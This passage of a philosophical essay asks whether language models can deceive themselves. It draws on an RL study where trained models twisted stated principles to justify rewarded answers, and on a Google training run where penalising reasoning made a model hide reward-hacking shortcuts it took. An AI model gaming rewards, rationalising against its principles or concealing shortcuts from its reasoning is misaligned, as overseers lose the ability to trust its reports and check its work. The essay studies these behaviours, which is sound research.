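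The 36 people who had seen the answers predicted scores on the second test that were too high by an average of 0.73 standard deviations. The gap fell to 0.35 on the third test, after one disappointment, and to 0.20 on the fourth, which was too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size. The control group's predictions didn't differ significantly from their scores on any of these tests. In a second study, people deceived themselves again later despite what they had learned about their true ability.

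These people knew they'd had the answers, but they didn't use this knowledge when predicting their scores. A fragmentationist might say that the knowledge was in another fragment. But the results can be explained without fragmentation, or even a motive. Someone who reads an answer can easily come to think she would have known it anyway. So she could overestimate herself without wanting to be clever, and then correct herself as the disappointing scores came in. The comparison with the control group shows only the effect of having the answers, so it doesn't show whether wanting a high score also had an effect.

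Chance and her colleagues had come closer to testing motive in an earlier paper, *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (2011). People who had seen the answers still predicted inflated scores when inaccurate predictions cost them money. We would expect this if they didn't realise they were biased, but it is somewhat awkward for Mele's reply, which implies that a stronger desire to avoid a mistake should reduce the bias. The money may have been too little to matter. A certificate recognising high scores, by contrast, inflated their predictions further. That suggests a motive, although people might also have taken the certificate as evidence of their ability.

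Later researchers have used similar designs. In *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* (2019), 47 people estimated numbers of dots. One group could see an answer on the screen and was told, ambiguously, that they could check their answers but should do their own work. *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025) describes self-deception as a positive belief about oneself that persists despite contradictory evidence. By itself, this description would also cover someone who learns slowly from bad results and has no wish to avoid them.

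A better test would give everyone the answers and make a high score unwelcome for half of them, perhaps by requiring high scorers to return for a tedious extra session. If that half's predictions were as inflated as the other half's, a wish to be clever couldn't be the main cause. To look for fragments as well, researchers could ask everyone how many questions they would have got right without the answers. People who estimated this accurately, but ignored it when predicting their next score, would have information that was available for one task but not the other.

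### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

A language model has no marriage or job to lose, so it is less obvious what could function as a wish. One candidate is the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used this method on Llama 3 8B, a small model that they trained to write out its reasoning before answering. In one dataset, the model had to recommend either an immediate benefit or a larger, delayed one. In another, it chose between a safe option and a risky one. They trained a separate model to favour each of these four options, and rewarded a fifth for complying with harmful requests. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the researchers used the best and the worst to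 adjust its weights. They went through the questions ten times.

They then tested the models on about 60 new questions in each setting, with a prompt listing principles that opposed the models' training. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly misread them or played them down to justify their answers. One model, told to favour long-term benefit, recommended taking the immediate benefit and reasoned, "I may not even need it in a year".

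A model rewarded for safe choices produced arguments for safety when its principles called for risk, and one rewarded for risky choices produced arguments for risk when its principles called for safety. Similarly, participants in the paper-strip experiment reasoned differently about the same result depending on which conclusion they wanted.

Howe and Carroll used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also rated 50 examples, and those scores matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. The ratings seem reasonably reliable, but they ran each experiment only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary. Their main prompt also encouraged rationalisation, because it asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles. When they told the models to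 apply the principles strictly from the start, compliance was higher on average, though in most settings it still fell during training.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A model that engages in motivated reasoning "thinks what it wants to think", and its written reasoning could be an accurate record of a biased process. Only motivated reasoning would resemble self-deception, since a person who hides her real reasons from others may know what they are. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for motivated reasoning in a model's activations before and after it writes its reasoning. If a probe could identify the conclusion beforehand, this would be evidence that the reasons came after the conclusion.

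Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the models deceived themselves. Recommending an immediate benefit isn't a false belief. The best candidate is the belief that the recommendation follows the principles, and we would need to know whether the model relied on that belief elsewhere. For example, we could show the same model its recommendation in a new conversation, without its reasoning, and ask whether it follows the principles. If it answered no, it could judge correctly in one setting but not the other. Howe and Carroll ran a related test with the original, untrained Llama model as the judge. In a growing number of cases, the judge recognised that an answer broke the principles when it saw only the answer, but not when it also saw the reasoning. However, the judge was persuaded by an argument that was new to it, so we don't need fragments to explain why its verdict changed.

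### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A training run that Google described in October 2026 looks more like a division. Models in training sometimes reward hack, which means they earn a high score by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

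The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. During training, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

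We could describe this in terms of compartments. One fragment contains the information that the solution is a shortcut and guides the program the model writes, while another lacks that information and guides the reasoning. But a trained habit of omission explains the same figures. The penalty discouraged certain words, and the model came to write them less often. If Google had penalised the word "banana", the model would presumably have stopped writing about bananas, and nobody would conclude that one of its fragments lacked the information that bananas exist.

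The two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose the model has copied the expected answers into its program, so that the program passes the tests but will fail on anything new. If the model has only learned not to mention this, it should still plan as though the program will fail, and bet against it if asked while reasoning. If the information is unavailable to its reasoning, it should bet that the program will work, but bet correctly when a different task gives it access to the information. Google's figures describe what the model wrote and which solutions it produced, so they can't show which prediction is right. Until someone tests them, the habit of omission is the better explanation because it assumes less.

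A habit of not mentioning something isn't self-deception. A man who has learned not to mention his debts at dinner still knows that he has them, and Sam would be in the same position if he had merely stopped talking about Jones. Gibson also writes about omission, but his self-deceivers fail to look for evidence or to appreciate it, and this keeps a false belief in place.

### Is reward a kind of desire?

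Suppose researchers found that a reward had divided a model's information and kept the model from using an unwelcome fact. Whether this would be self-deception depends on whether a reward can take the place of a desire.

There is a reasonable case that a language model's divided belief can be self-deception. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, training rewarded certain choices, and the models came to treat their principles as favouring those choices, even on questions they had not seen in training. An interpretationist could say that a model rewarded for choosing immediate benefits wants them. The past reward is not evidence that the model's principles favour immediate benefits, just as the wish of Davidson's young man was not evidence about his calves.

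But the young man has his wish while he is forming the belief, whereas the model is no longer being rewarded when it answers a question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a set of pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. On this picture, reward resembles natural selection. Selection has made moths fly towards lights without giving them any desire that would explain it, and a reward could make a model twist its principles without giving it a wish that they were different. Gibson would also object that biased reasoning isn't enough for self-deception, since self-deceivers must themselves help maintain the belief, for a reason that comes from what they want.

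However, the history of a disposition doesn't settle what it is. Evolution gave people many of their desires, and these are still desires. To count as a desire, what training produced in the model must combine with the model's current beliefs to guide what it does. For example, a person who wants her money soon will choose the option labelled "later" once she learns that the labels are swapped. A trained model that learned this and kept arguing for the option labelled "now" would have only a habit. If it instead began to misread its principles in favour of "later", it would be pursuing an outcome.

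Researchers could then repeat the experiment with Don's motive on a model without further training. They could change what the model had to gain within a conversation and see whether it could now use the fact it had been neglecting, along with unrelated details from the same source. Sam's bias should respond to such a change. If he fell in love with someone else and hoped for an easy divorce, he would no longer have the same reason to explain away Sally's late evenings, and he might quickly remember everything his friend had told him.
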